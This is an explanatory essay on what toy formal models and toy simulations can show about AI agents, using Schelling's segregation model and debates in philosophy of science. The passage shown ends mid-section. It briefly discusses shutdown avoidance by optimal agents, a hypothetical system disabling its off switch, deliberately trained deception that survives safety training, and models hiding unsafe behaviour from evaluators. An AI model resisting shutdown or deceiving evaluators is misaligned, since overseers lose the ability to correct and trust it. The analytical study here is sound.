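# What toy formal models and toy simulations can each establish about AI agency

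## What are toy formal models and toy simulations of an agent?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions in response to its situation. Examples include a chess program, a robot vacuum cleaner, and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) with a computer to operate and a task to finish. Researchers studying how agents behave often begin with something far simpler. Some use a toy formal model, which is a very simple mathematical description of an agent and its situation, and prove results from it. Others build a toy simulation, which is a very simple artificial world in which they run programmed or trained agents and record what the agents do.

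Most scientific models represent some part of the world, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* calls the model's target. In AI research the target might be one product already on sale, or a whole class of systems that nobody has built yet. Learning about a model does not guarantee learning about its target. For example, engineers who drag a 1:100 model ship through water can measure its resistance exactly, but they cannot multiply the result by a hundred to get the resistance of the real ship. The relation between the two is nonlinear and complicated, and the engineers have to work it out separately.

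Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, describe toy models as highly idealized and extremely simple, and don't use "toy" as an insult. An idealization is an assumption that the modeller deliberately makes despite knowing it is false of the target, usually to keep the problem tractable. Some idealizations leave things out, as when an astronomer ignores every other planet when computing the Earth's orbit. Others distort, as when an economist assumes perfectly rational buyers. Reutlinger and colleagues count both kinds as literally false statements about the target. They also see no sharp line between toy models and other models, since models differ by degree in how simple they are and, separately, in how idealized they are.

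### The parts of a formal agent

The standard mathematical description of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states (the situations the agent can be in), actions that move the agent between them, sometimes with an element of chance, and a reward for each state. The reward is a number that need not correspond to any feeling or to what the designers wanted. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and it is optimal if no other rule gives more expected reward.

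Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use this framework to study whether intelligent agents would tend to resist being switched off. Shutdown can be represented in an MDP as a terminal state, which an agent can never leave because every action leads back to it. They model a "highly intelligent agent" as an optimal policy. They acknowledge that this is an idealization, because even policies that outperform humans are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

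### Theorems, hand-written agents and trained agents

People use "toy model" for at least three quite different objects, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

In a toy formal model, a researcher states assumptions about an idealized agent and proves a theorem from them, without running anything. For example, Turner and colleagues prove that in Markov decision processes (MDPs) with certain symmetries, most ways of assigning rewards to states make it optimal for the agent to keep its options open. The conclusion holds in every case that meets the assumptions, however large or strange, but may not hold in other cases.

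In a simulation with hand-written agents, by contrast, a programmer specifies the rules each agent follows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) calls a simulation agent-based when each individual follows its own local rules and no overall equation governs the group. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Agents of two colours start at random positions on a grid, and an agent moves to an empty spot if fewer than about 30% of its neighbours share its colour. After a few rounds the grid has sorted itself into blocks of a single colour, though no rule refers to segregation. The combined effect of the rules is surprising, but anyone can look up in the code why a particular agent moved.

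When researchers train a toy agent, they write the artificial world, the reward and the learning procedure, and training produces the policy. The policy is usually stored in the weights of a neural network and can't simply be read from them, so finding out what the agent learned takes further empirical work. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu divides such a setup into the network and the data, either of which can be simple while the other is complex. On Liu's definition, a tiny network on a tiny task is a toy, but so is a full-sized language model on an artificially clean task. Liu also reports the usual complaint that what works in a toy may fail in the real system, or may work there for entirely different reasons. To address this, Liu proposes moving from the toy to the real system one feature at a time and looking for the point where the behaviour changes.

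Trained agents have an advantage over Schelling's coloured squares, which only stand in for people. A neural network trained in a toy world is a real neural network, and its training procedure may closely resemble the one used for commercial systems, so it is partly a model of the target and partly a small example of it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) compares experiments of this kind to laboratory work on model organisms, which researchers value for control over causes rather than resemblance to life in the wild. Its example is a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained deceptive behaviour into language models and found that it persisted through later safety training. This is good evidence that such behaviour can survive safety training once it is present, but much weaker evidence about how often it would arise without being deliberately trained in.

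### Shutdown or continue

A small example shows the difference between proving a result about a model and running a simulation of it. An agent can pick "shutdown", which leads to a single end state, or "continue", which lets it choose between two other end states. The rewards of the three end states are drawn independently from the same continuous probability distribution, so ties have probability zero. The agent knows all three rewards, makes no mistakes, and counts only the reward of the end state it reaches. How often is continuing the optimal choice?

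X₀ is the shutdown reward, and X₁ and X₂ are the other two rewards. Continuing is optimal whenever X₁ or X₂ exceeds X₀. All three are drawn independently from the same distribution, so each has a 1/3 chance of being the largest. Continuing is therefore optimal with probability 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Counting gives the same result. Any three different rewards, say 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the three end states in six orders, and in four of them the 3 is on the continuing side. Turner and colleagues generalize this by permuting the rewards among the states of an MDP and comparing how many of the resulting assignments favour each action.

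The simulation is a short program that draws three random numbers between 0 and 1, checks whether the larger of the last two exceeds the first, and repeats this 10,000 times. The proportion of "continue" verdicts is about 0.667. Its standard error, the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value, is √(2/3 × 1/3 ÷ 10,000), or about 0.005. About 95% of runs will give a proportion between 0.657 and 0.676, and halving that range requires four times as many draws.

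It is debatable whether this is a simulation. It is a Monte Carlo method, which uses random numbers to calculate a property of a mathematical model, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some philosophers do not count such methods as simulations because they do not imitate any process in the world. The 10,000 draws are more like a second way of doing the sum than like Schelling's grid. Both cases use the same model and differ only in how the answer is calculated, which makes them unusually easy to compare.

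The proof covers every continuous distribution, including evenly spread rewards, bell-shaped ones, and ones with enormous outliers. The program tested only one distribution, and running it on fifty more would not guarantee the same result for the next. The proof also explains the result. The agent tends to continue because two of the three places where the best reward could be are on that side, and nothing in the set-up resembles a survival instinct. Finally, the proof shows which assumptions the result depends on. If each reward were the flip of a fair coin, 0 or 1, the two choices would tie half the time, so continuing would no longer be the better choice with probability 2/3.

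The runs have their own uses. They catch mistakes: someone who reasoned that two choices must mean even odds would see a result more than thirty standard errors away from 0.5. They also keep working where the proof stops. Give the shutdown reward a different distribution from the other two and the symmetry is gone, but the program needs only one changed line to produce a new estimate. It can record other quantities along the way, such as how much the agent gains by continuing. With draws between 0 and 1, the better continuing state pays 2/3 on average against 1/2 for shutdown. (This 2/3, which also appears in the paper by Turner and colleagues, is an average reward and has nothing to do with the probability above. It changes with the distribution, while the probability does not.)

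A program can also model an agent that does not choose optimally. Suppose the agent learns by trying each opening move once, picking one of the two continuing states at random when it continues, and from then on repeats whichever move gave the higher reward. It compares one randomly drawn reward from each move, so it settles on continuing only half the time. The theorem remains true, but it doesn't apply to this agent because it concerns optimal choice.

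Neither method addresses whether the rewards of real AI systems resemble independent draws. Turner and colleagues raise this point about their own, more general result. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward, which is a reason not to treat every assignment of rewards as equally likely. Settling the question requires information about how developers actually train their systems, which more proofs or longer runs would not provide.

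### Five kinds of claim

*Probing Possibilities*, a paper on toy, minimal and exploratory models, argues that such models can teach us about what could exist in the world as well as what does. For work on agents, it helps to distinguish more kinds of claim than these two, because a single toy model can strongly support one kind and give no support to another.

| Kind of claim | Version from the shutdown example | What settles it within the model |
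|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | An agent with no survival drive can do best by continuing | One worked case or one run |
| Something is impossible | An optimal agent never shuts down when a better end state is open to it | A proof; a run can only refute it |
| Something is to be expected | Continuing is optimal more often than not | A proof or many runs, for a stated distribution of rewards |
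| Something has a certain size | Continuing is optimal two times in three | The same, with every relevant detail fixed |
| Something is the actual cause | A real system avoided shutdown because continuing left it more options | Nothing; the evidence has to come from the real system |

Claims about what to expect rest on an unstated assumption about how to weight the cases, because "more often than not" has no meaning without one. Claims about size are the most fragile, because almost any change to the set-up changes the number. An impossibility proof is conclusive, but only for systems that satisfy its premises, and a premise such as "the agent always chooses optimally" may not hold for any system that anyone ever builds.

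Readers most often go wrong when they use a toy model to explain what caused a real event. Suppose a deployed system disables its own off switch. The toy model fits this event, but so would an instruction to finish the task no matter what, or training text full of fictional robots that resist being shut down. Philosophers would say that the model provides a how-possibly explanation (how the event could have come about) but not a how-actually explanation (how it did). To get the second kind, investigators would have to intervene on the system itself, for example by removing the instruction and checking whether the behaviour stops.

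### Why alignment researchers need stand-ins

Alignment is the technical problem of ensuring that highly capable AI systems have objectives and behaviour compatible with human values. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) describes it as a problem of showing that certain failures will not happen. Alignment research has to justify that claim with very high confidence, whereas most AI research demonstrates that a system can do something. Researchers also cannot ethically test a system until it breaks if the failure could be catastrophic. Aviation regulators likewise demand evidence that disasters will be extraordinarily rare, but they have long accident records and well-defined failure modes to work from. Advanced AI has neither, so the evidence is sparse and mostly indirect.

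Some researchers conclude that the study of agents must rely mainly on mathematics. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) defends the field of that name, which seeks a mathematical theory of what agents are and how idealized agents reason and choose. Altair argues that powerful agents do not exist yet and that creating them for experiments would be far too dangerous. Existing models do not help either, in Altair's view, because they do not display the phenomenon being studied. Altair compares the field to the theory of computation, much of which mathematicians worked out before anyone had built a general-purpose computer.

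An anonymous commenter on the post objected that humans and current AI models are both at least partly agents and can both be studied. The commenter wrote that a theory that explains nothing about either gives little reason for confidence about the first really powerful system. Another reader replied that Turing machines and information theory also began as pure thought. That is a fair defence of starting from pure thought, but it does not explain how researchers would discover that a particular formalism is the wrong one.

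The objection has also become stronger since Altair wrote in August 2025. According to Computer Weekly, the 2026 International AI Safety Report still judged AI systems incapable of creating a loss-of-control scenario and found too little evidence to determine when or how that might change. But in the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (July 2026), more than a hundred contributors describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical obstacle to safety testing and an early warning of worse. Researchers can therefore already observe some of the relevant behaviour in systems weaker than the ones that worry them most. Observation alone might not settle matters even when those stronger systems arrive because, as Navaie points out, an advanced model may hide unsafe behaviour during evaluation. A clean test result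 could therefore come from a safe system or from one that recognized the test.

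## What can a model known to be false teach us?

Philosophers of science disagree about how an idealized model can teach us about its target, and for more than twenty years much of their debate has been about one example, Schelling's model of segregation. Most think social scientists learned something from the model, but they disagree about what the lesson was and what justified drawing it.

### Schelling's checkerboard

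The model is simple enough to run by hand. Sugden (2000), in *Credible Worlds*, describes the version in Schelling's 1978 book, which needs only a sheet of paper and two kinds of coin, dimes and pennies:

1. Draw a grid of eight squares by eight.
2. Scatter the coins over it, one to a square, and leave some squares empty.
3. Decide what makes a coin "content". A typical rule is that at least a third of its neighbours, meaning the coins on the squares around it, must be of its own type.
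4. Find a coin that is not content and move it to the nearest empty square where it would be, even if the move upsets other coins.
5. Repeat until every coin is content.

The coins tend strongly to sort into blocks, as the coloured agents did in the previous section. Suppose a dime has six neighbours, two of them dimes. That is exactly a third, so it stays. If one of those two dimes moves away, the original dime has one dime among five neighbours, or 20%, and must move too. The dime that left can also force out a penny next to its new position. If that penny had two pennies among six neighbours, it now has two among seven, about 29%, and must move. One move can set off several more, and because a coin settles only where there are already enough of its own type, the moves keep adding to existing clusters.

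Schelling let the coins stand for any two recognizable groups, such as officers and enlisted men or surfers and swimmers, but housing in American cities was an important case. He doubted that nearly all Americans wanted neighbourhoods as sharply divided as the ones they had. He suggested that people might accept or even like a mixed area and dislike only being heavily outnumbered. He had noticed a similar pattern in the cafeteria of a baseball training camp, where a player would casually join a mixed table but hesitate to be the seventh at a table with six players of the other colour.

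The model is false as a description of Chicago or Detroit. Reutlinger and colleagues list some of its false assumptions: agents know the colour of everyone nearby, they can always move when they are dissatisfied, their income and education make no difference, and they start out scattered at random, although the residents of those cities never were.

Schelling claimed little for his segregation model. He wrote that such exercises can discredit some propositions that begin "It stands to reason that", and can persuade us that "certain mechanisms could work". Sugden thinks this undersells what Schelling was doing. The baseball cafeteria example is there to convince readers that real people have the mild preferences in the model, and Schelling wouldn't need it if he only wanted a counterexample. On Sugden's reading, Schelling is suggesting that such preferences exist, that cities are segregated,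 and that the preferences are a cause of the segregation. The coins in the model are supposed to support the causal claim, but it is hard to say how they could.

### Isolating a cause

One answer compares false assumptions to laboratory controls. A chemist purifies a sample to see how one substance behaves without the others. Similarly, *MISSing the World. Models as Isolations and Credible Surrogate Systems* (Mäki, 2009) argues that Schelling assumes away zoning, collective action and large income differences to examine the effect of preferences alone. Mäki calls this isolation. The model can be wrong about nearly everything else as long as the mechanism it isolates also operates in real cities.

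Sugden had already objected that much of Schelling's checkerboard isolates nothing. It is hard to see what one could remove from a real city, such as Norwich, to leave a grid of identical squares. Schelling made up the grid rather than deriving it by stripping a city down.

Mäki replies that isolation describes what the finished model achieves, however the modeller built it. Chemists sometimes purify a substance by adding something to it. Likewise, economists assume that buyers have perfect information in order to take the search for information out of the model, though the assumption seems to give buyers a superhuman mental power.

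This is a good reply to the charge that invented features rule out isolation. It also leaves the modeller with a job to do, because an invented feature might be producing the result. If coins only formed blocks on square grids, the model would isolate a fact about square grids. Sugden is fairly confident that they would do the same on triangles or hexagons, though he describes this as an inductive inference. He has no proof that segregation must occur even on the original board, or that it is highly probable. He ran the model on a computer with various settings and it kept happening. (Philosophers call this kind of checking, in which the modeller swaps doubtful assumptions for others, robustness analysis.)

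Successfully isolating a mechanism doesn't show that it operates anywhere. Mäki accepts this, and says that Schelling's model isolates a possible mechanism. He distinguishes a conceivable mechanism, which fits our general beliefs about people and societies, from a plausible one, which we think is probably operating in a particular place. Judging plausibility requires evidence from that place, and Schelling did not supply any.

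### Credible worlds

Sugden's own account begins with a gap in the logic. Suppose someone spells out everything the checkerboard assumes: if people lived on a grid, and came in two colours, and moved by this rule, and so on, then their city would become segregated. Sugden remarks that this "is not an empirical claim at all: it is a theorem". Schelling wants his readers to believe something about real cities, and deduction cannot take them there, because a deductive conclusion is never stronger than its premises. Readers have to make an inductive leap, which could take any of three forms:

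- **Explanation.** Mild preferences cause segregation in the model. Real people have mild preferences and real cities are segregated. So the preferences probably cause the segregation in real cities too.
- **Prediction.** Mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and real people have them. So we should expect to find segregated cities.
- **Abduction** (reasoning from effect to cause). Mild preferences cause segregation in the model, and real cities are segregated. So real people probably have mild preferences.

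Sugden argues that we can make such leaps with more confidence when the model is credible, meaning that it describes a world that could exist given what we know about how the real one works. He compares it to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but whose readers can judge whether such people could exist and would act that way. A credible model's assumptions have to fit together, so its agents shouldn't be brilliant in one situation and follow crude rules of thumb in another for no reason. The assumptions also have to fit what we know about real causes, but they need not match any actual case, just as a novelist can decide that a middle-aged Englishman is 48 and comes from Ipswich.

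Sugden then draws a comparison with ordinary induction. Someone who finds segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia, Detroit and Pittsburgh will expect to find it in Cleveland, assuming that similar forces are at work there, "whatever these may be". Sugden asks why the checkerboard can't serve as a model of Cleveland if Baltimore can, since the checkerboard's layout is hardly less like Cleveland's than Baltimore's is.

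The comparison fails at the phrase "whatever these may be." We can generalize from Baltimore to Cleveland without knowing what causes segregation, because Baltimore contains all the causes, including any that nobody has thought of, and Cleveland probably shares most of them. The checkerboard contains only the cause that Schelling put there. If a city is divided because mortgage lenders refuse Black applicants, the effect will be present in Baltimore but missing from the checkerboard.

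Cartwright (2009) raises a related objection in *If no capacities then no credible worlds. But can models reveal capacities?* A capacity, in Cartwright's sense, is a power that a cause carries from one situation to another. Gravity, for example, still pulls on a feather when the air is holding it up. If mild preferences have a stable capacity to push people apart, then what they do on the board is a guide to what they contribute in Chicago. Without that capacity, a credible story about an imaginary city gives no reason to expect anything of a real one. Economics has few general principles, so its models need many structural assumptions (a grid, two types of agent, a rule for moving) to yield any interesting result. Those assumptions are false of the real situation, and the result clearly depends on them. Cartwright concludes that an inductive leap from model to world "seems a bad bet". In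 an interview about physics, *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie* (The Philosophers' Magazine), Cartwright similarly called induction beyond what has been shown to work "a kind of leap of faith".

Sugden defended his account against the capacities view in *Credible worlds, capacities and mechanisms*, arguing that it captures significant aspects of what scientists do. It probably does, and *Credible Worlds* explains convincingly why theorists say nothing at the point where their argument needs an inductive step. But describing how scientists reason doesn't justify reasoning that way. About actual causes, Cartwright has the stronger argument. The inductive step would be reasonable if there were evidence that mild preferences behave the same way across different real situations, but the checkerboard cannot provide that evidence.

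### Ruling out "it must be so"

A more modest lesson would not require the leap. Suppose people believe that sharp segregation is always the result of strong prejudice or deliberate policy. That is a claim of necessity, and a single possible exception refutes it. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff argues that Schelling's model matters because it supplies one. On his account, someone learns from a model when considering it justifiably changes their confidence in a hypothesis, and a model can lower our confidence that something is necessary, or that it is impossible, without resembling anything real. He calls such models minimal: they have no relation of similarity to the world, are not constrained by natural laws and isolate no real factor. (Robert Batterman and Collin Rice, who also write about minimal models, use the term more loosely and allow some link to the world.)

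Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, replies that a model with no link to cities cannot justify changing one's mind about cities. Grüne-Yanoff's side needs to say which feature of the model makes learning possible. Loosening the definition of "minimal" to include models whose similarity to the world nobody has yet established makes the claim that we can learn from some minimal models trivial. And if no model is minimal in the strict sense, the claim applies to no models. In the shorter *No Learning from Minimal Models* (2015), Fumagalli allows that people can learn once they add information or presuppositions about the target, but then what they learn comes partly from those additions.

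Fumagalli is right about strictly minimal models. If a tray of magnets sorted itself into blocks when someone shook it, nobody would take that as proof that a city can become segregated without strong prejudice. Schelling's checkerboard, unlike the tray, seems relevant because real people notice who their neighbours are and move house. This links the model to its target, so it is not minimal in Grüne-Yanoff's sense.

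Part of the modest lesson holds even without that link. Schelling targeted propositions that "stand to reason", and many people who thought segregation required strong prejudice had probably never studied any cities. They relied on the general principle that a sharp pattern in a group must reflect a sharp preference in its members. The coins are a counterexample to that principle, which was supposed to hold for any group following any rules. The belief about cities might still be true, but the principle is no longer a reason to hold it.

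To refute the belief itself, a model must describe a possible city, so we need a way to tell possible cities from impossible ones. Sugden and Grüne-Yanoff both rely on credibility for this. Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, points out that credible stories can describe impossible things. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, police arrest people for crimes that psychics have seen in advance. The plot depends on backwards causation, which may be impossible, but it is coherent and gives the reader no reason to suspect a problem. An early science-fiction story about a disturbance in the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, would have seemed credible to its first readers.

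The obvious fix is to trust judgements of credibility only from people with the right background knowledge. Sjölin Wirling agrees but says that defenders of credibility have not specified what that knowledge is or how anyone acquires it. They also need to say what kind of possibility they mean. Knowing the laws of physics would help someone judge what is physically possible, but nobody doubted that those laws allow mildly prejudiced people to live apart. Schelling's readers wanted to know whether this could happen in a society at all like theirs, and society has few exceptionless laws that could help them judge.

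Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff later wrote a joint defence of minimal models, which Fumagalli summarizes and rejects in *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*. They distinguish epistemic possibility (for all we know, mild preferences divided Chicago) from objective possibility (a city could become divided this way, whatever anyone knows about Chicago). They argue that critics of minimal models have been discussing the wrong kind. The distinction is useful, because historians might one day rule out mild preferences as the cause in Chicago without showing that no city could divide that way. But it doesn't meet Fumagalli's original demand, because a claim of objective possibility about cities still has to rest on something known about cities.

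For Schelling's model, ordinary experience supplies much of what Sjölin Wirling asks for. Most readers have spent their lives among people and have a fair idea of what people can be like. This makes the checkerboard a reasonable guide to how segregation could happen, though such experience isn't a theory of background knowledge.

### Embedded and autonomous toy models

Some toy models do more than this, and Reutlinger and colleagues explain the difference by whether the model belongs to a well-confirmed general theory. They call a toy model embedded if it is a model of such a theory and autonomous if it is not. Their example of an embedded model is the Sun with a single planet. It is as false as the checkerboard, but because it belongs to Newtonian mechanics, an astronomer can add Jupiter, calculate how much the orbit changes, and so learn how large an error came from leaving Jupiter out.

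That knowledge helps to decide whether a model can give a how-actually explanation or only a how-possibly one. In a how-actually explanation, the assumptions that do the explaining must be true or approximately true, a requirement that Reutlinger and colleagues call the veridicality condition. On their account, an embedded toy model gives how-actually understanding if scientists can use the theory behind it to interpret and justify its idealizations in a way that meets this condition, and if they can grasp the resulting explanation.

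Reutlinger and colleagues consider three ways of justifying an idealization, and Schelling's checkerboard model has trouble with all of them. The Sun-and-planet model's idealizations are justified because its underlying theory guides scientists in removing them one by one, but no theory of cities does this for the checkerboard. A modeller might instead treat a false assumption as a claim that some factor makes no difference. For the checkerboard, that would mean claiming that income is irrelevant to where people live, which nobody can assume without further argument. Or the model might describe what preferences would do if nothing interfered. To apply that to a real city, where other factors do interfere, researchers would need a rule for combining causes, like the rule for adding forces in physics, and they don't have one. Reutlinger and colleagues therefore say that the checkerboard gives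 how-possibly understanding, though they don't say the same of every autonomous model.

Borrowing equations from a well-confirmed theory isn't enough to embed a model in it. In 2000 the physicists Adrian Drăgulescu and Victor Yakovenko published a model in which agents have no properties except an amount of money. Two agents meet at random and pool their money, then one gets a random fraction of the pool and the other gets the rest. If they bring 30 and 70 and the fraction is 0.2, they leave with 20 and 80. The model imitates gas molecules that exchange energy when they collide, and it reproduces important features of income distributions in many real economies. Reutlinger and colleagues still class it as autonomous, because statistical mechanics has been confirmed for gases but not for wages. The model was still useful because it inspired a successor, in which agents save part of their money,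 that fits the income data better.

Adding realism can make a model harder to understand. The sociologist Peter Hedström built a model of youth unemployment in Stockholm with 87,924 agents, using demographic data on the city's 20-to-24-year-olds. The model is autonomous but far less idealized than the checkerboard. Reutlinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can grasp such a model well enough to understand unemployment through it.

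The philosopher James Nguyen thinks this approach reads toy models too literally. In *It's not a game: accurate representation with toy models* (2019), he rejects the assumption that a model must resemble its target to represent it accurately. A map that shows roads in red can be accurate although the roads are not red, as long as its users know how to read it. Read properly, the checkerboard model implies that a city whose residents have weak preferences about their neighbours' colour is susceptible to segregation, not that Chicago will divide into blocks. The claim about susceptibility is less precise but much more general, and it can be true of a city where something else prevents segregation, just as a smoker can be susceptible to lung cancer and never develop it.

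Nguyen argues persuasively that a toy model can support a true statement about a real system if the statement is about a tendency. He also thinks it plausible that the checkerboard explains how segregation actually comes about, but this doesn't follow, because a city might have the tendency and be segregated for some other reason, as a smoker might get lung cancer from asbestos. The test is whether the city would still be segregated if its residents had no such mild preferences, and there is some reason to think that American cities would be. The geographer William Clark concluded in 1992 that many residents want large proportions of their own group nearby, a stronger preference than the one in the model. The sociologists Douglas Massey and Nancy Denton blamed discrimination in housing. These findings count against using Nguyen's statement about susceptibility to explain Chicago, though they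 don't make the statement false.

### Where toy models of AI agents belong

By this classification, nearly all toy models of AI agents are autonomous. Astronomers have a well-tested theory of how Jupiter affects the Earth's orbit, but AI researchers have no theory with a comparable record for predicting how an agent's behaviour will change when it moves from a grid of twenty squares to the open internet, or when training stops well short of the best possible policy.

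The theorems of Turner and colleagues about optimal policies in Markov decision processes belong to a rigorous general theory of decision problems and their best solutions, not an empirical theory of what training produces. Good mathematics can make this easy to overlook. The income model is in much the same position, with excellent equations that nobody has confirmed for the systems in question.

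Reutlinger and colleagues mention an intermediate case. Physicists sometimes picture a proton as a hard bag in which quarks move freely. The picture doesn't follow from quantum chromodynamics, the accepted theory of quarks, but a plausible story connects the two. Toy models of AI agents often come with a story as well, for instance that training rewards success, so a very well-trained system will behave roughly like an optimal one. That story may be right, but it doesn't yet connect the models to a theory as well tested as quantum chromodynamics.

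One exception is claims whose premises real systems satisfy by construction. Every AI system that runs on an ordinary computer is a program, so a proof that no program can solve a certain problem in general applies to all such systems, however simple the example used to explain it. Most questions people have about AI agents, such as whether they will accept being switched off, are not of this kind.

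By default, then, such a model offers a how-possibly explanation, which can still be worth having. Many people find it obvious that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to avoid being shut down. The three-outcome example in the previous section refutes that reasoning without any evidence about real systems, just as Schelling's coins refuted the assumption that segregation requires strong prejudice.

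The credibility of a toy AI agent is harder to judge than that of Schelling's coins. Schelling's readers could draw on a lifetime of experience with people. Nobody has that kind of experience with trained neural networks, and many readers have films and novels about robots to draw on instead, which are the kind of source Sjölin Wirling warns about.

Sugden's comparison with Baltimore fits toy agents that researchers train better, because they are themselves trained networks. Training may well have affected them in the same ways it affects networks in general, including ways no researcher has thought of. Sugden makes a similar point about fruit flies, which biologists use to study evolution in other species, sometimes including humans. The biologists are betting that fruit flies and humans share certain basic mechanisms, not that a fruit fly is a simplified human. An AI researcher who generalizes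 from a small trained agent to a commercial one is making the same kind of bet, and has to find out by experiment which mechanisms the two agents share.

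## How can we show that the left-out details do not matter?

Most modellers, unlike astronomers, have no theory for calculating how large an error an omission causes. They can still try to show that what they left out makes no difference to the result. Sometimes they can prove that all systems in a class behave alike, whatever their details. More often they change the doubtful assumptions a few at a time and check whether the result still holds.

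### Universality

Many philosophers think that a model explains its target by sharing the important features with it, such as a causal mechanism. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, call these common-features accounts and argue that they miss how some very simple models work. On their view, a minimal model explains because scientists have an argument that the details separating it from real systems are irrelevant to the behaviour in question. (Grüne-Yanoff's minimal models, by contrast, have no link to the world at all.)

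Physicists call it universality when systems that differ in their small-scale details behave alike on a large scale. An example from probability theory shows how one can argue for it. A coin worth −1 or +1 has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and we can shift and shrink the six values of a fair die to give it the same average and variance. We then replace each pair of independent throws with their sum divided by √2, which keeps the variance at 1, and repeat the process with pairs of the new numbers. Excess kurtosis, one measure of how far a distribution is from a bell curve, halves at each step. After ten steps, it has gone from −2 to about −0.002 for the coin and from about −1.27 to about −0.001 for the die, and both distributions are very nearly bell curves.

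The procedure leaves the bell curve unchanged, so mathematicians call the curve a fixed point. Every distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 converges to it, which is why it no longer matters whether the numbers came from a coin or a die. The argument doesn't extend to distributions with infinite variance, which don't settle on this bell curve.

### Fluids and sex ratios

Batterman and Rice's main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of fluids in which particles move between points on a hexagonal grid according to a simple updating rule. Water contains no such grid, but averages over many grid points behave much like a real fluid. In a pipe, for instance, the momentum is greatest in the middle and falls towards the walls along a parabola, as it does in smoothly flowing water.

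McKenna explains in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* that the irrelevance argument here comes from the renormalization group, a family of techniques that treat whole physical systems much as the procedure above treats coins and dice. Physicists replace each block of neighbouring elements with one average element, which gives a coarser system with similar large-scale behaviour, and then repeat the step. Systems that arrive at the same fixed point form a universality class. The lattice gas and real fluids belong to the same class, whose members share three features: locality (each part affects only its neighbours), conservation of quantities such as momentum, and symmetry.

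An earlier lattice gas from the 1970s used a square grid and failed to reproduce ordinary fluid flow, because the directions of the grid lines affected the large-scale motion. A hexagonal grid is symmetrical enough to avoid this. Few people would have guessed in advance that the shape of the grid matters but the shape of the molecules does not.

Their other example, the biologist Ronald Fisher's 1930 sex-ratio model, does not use renormalization. Fisher wanted to explain why so many species produce about as many males as females. Every offspring has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation have the same total number of offspring as the females. Suppose 20 males and 80 females produce 160 offspring. Males then average eight offspring each and females two, so a son gives his parents four times as many grandchildren, on average, as a daughter does. If a tendency to have sons is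 heritable, it will spread until males are no longer scarce. If a son takes twice as many resources to raise as a daughter, the balance is one son to two daughters, because selection evens out the total resources parents put into each sex.

The explanation of the sex ratio itself shows why other details can be left out. It relies on every child having one mother and one father, on heritable differences between parents, and on a fixed rate at which parents can trade sons for daughters. Diet, body size and how a species determines sex can therefore matter only by disturbing one of those three things. Mathematical versions usually assume an infinite population, which no species has. But in a large finite population, chance shifts the ratio and the advantage of the rarer sex tends to bring it back.

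Biologists also know a good deal about where Fisher's reasoning fails. It assumes that sons compete for mates across the whole population. William Hamilton showed in 1967 that when brothers compete mainly with each other, extra sons are partly wasted. In his simplest model, n mothers lay their eggs in an isolated patch, and the offspring mate there before the daughters leave. The stable proportion of sons is (n − 1)/2n, which is a quarter for two mothers and approaches a half as n grows. So for some parasitic wasps, a model of the sex ratio needs to include where the young mate.

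### Lange's objections

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that Batterman and Rice's account allows explanation in both directions. If the lattice gas explains water because they are in the same universality class, water should explain the lattice gas equally well, but scientists don't use water to explain how a simple model behaves. McKenna answers that neither explains the other. Scientists want to explain why such different systems flow alike, and the renormalization argument does that.

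That deals with the asymmetry, but it greatly reduces the model's role. The lattice gas becomes one more member of the class, though an easy one to compute, and its relevance to the target depends on the argument that it belongs there. Batterman and Rice's account does not support using a toy model without such an argument, however closely its output resembles the target's behaviour.

Lange also argued that their account is a common-features account, because the lattice gas and water both lead to the same fixed point. McKenna accepts that one could call this a common feature, but replies that citing it doesn't tell us how accurate a model must be, whereas common-features accounts give the same answer for what a model must get right and for why it explains. This reply is less convincing. Locality, conservation and symmetry are ordinary shared features, and the argument applies to water only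 because water has them. To use the lattice gas for an unfamiliar substance, we would have to check that the substance has them too. So although resemblance may not be enough to explain anything, the argument that the other details are irrelevant still requires some resemblance between the model and the substance.

The remaining dispute is about how much an explanation must cover. Batterman and Rice want it to include why the shared features are necessary, why the other details are irrelevant, and why such different systems share those features. Lange points out that a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds. McKenna replies that, without answers to these further questions, the match between the lattice gas and water could be a lucky accident of the mathematics, and nobody would know how far to trust it. An engineer does need to know why the other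 details are irrelevant before relying on the model for a new pipe, so McKenna is right about those details. But Lange is right that the explanation can leave out why momentum is conserved, since the engineer doesn't need to know that.

### Robustness analysis

Few modellers outside physics have a proof that their omissions are harmless. The biologist Richard Levins suggested in 1966 that they study the same problem with several models that share a central assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that if the models agree, the result probably doesn't come from any one of the simplifications.

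A standard example is the Lotka–Volterra model of V prey and P predators:

- Rate of change of prey = rV − aVP
- Rate of change of predators = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey, m is the death rate of the predators, a measures how often predators catch prey, and b measures how well they turn food into offspring. Both populations hold steady when there are P = r/a predators and V = m/(ab) prey. With r = 0.4, m = 0.3, a = 0.01 and b = 0.5, there are 40 predators and 60 prey. A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.1 lowers r to 0.3 and raises m to 0.4, which moves the steady state to 30 predators and 80 prey. Biologists call this effect, in which poisoning both species leaves more prey, the Volterra principle.

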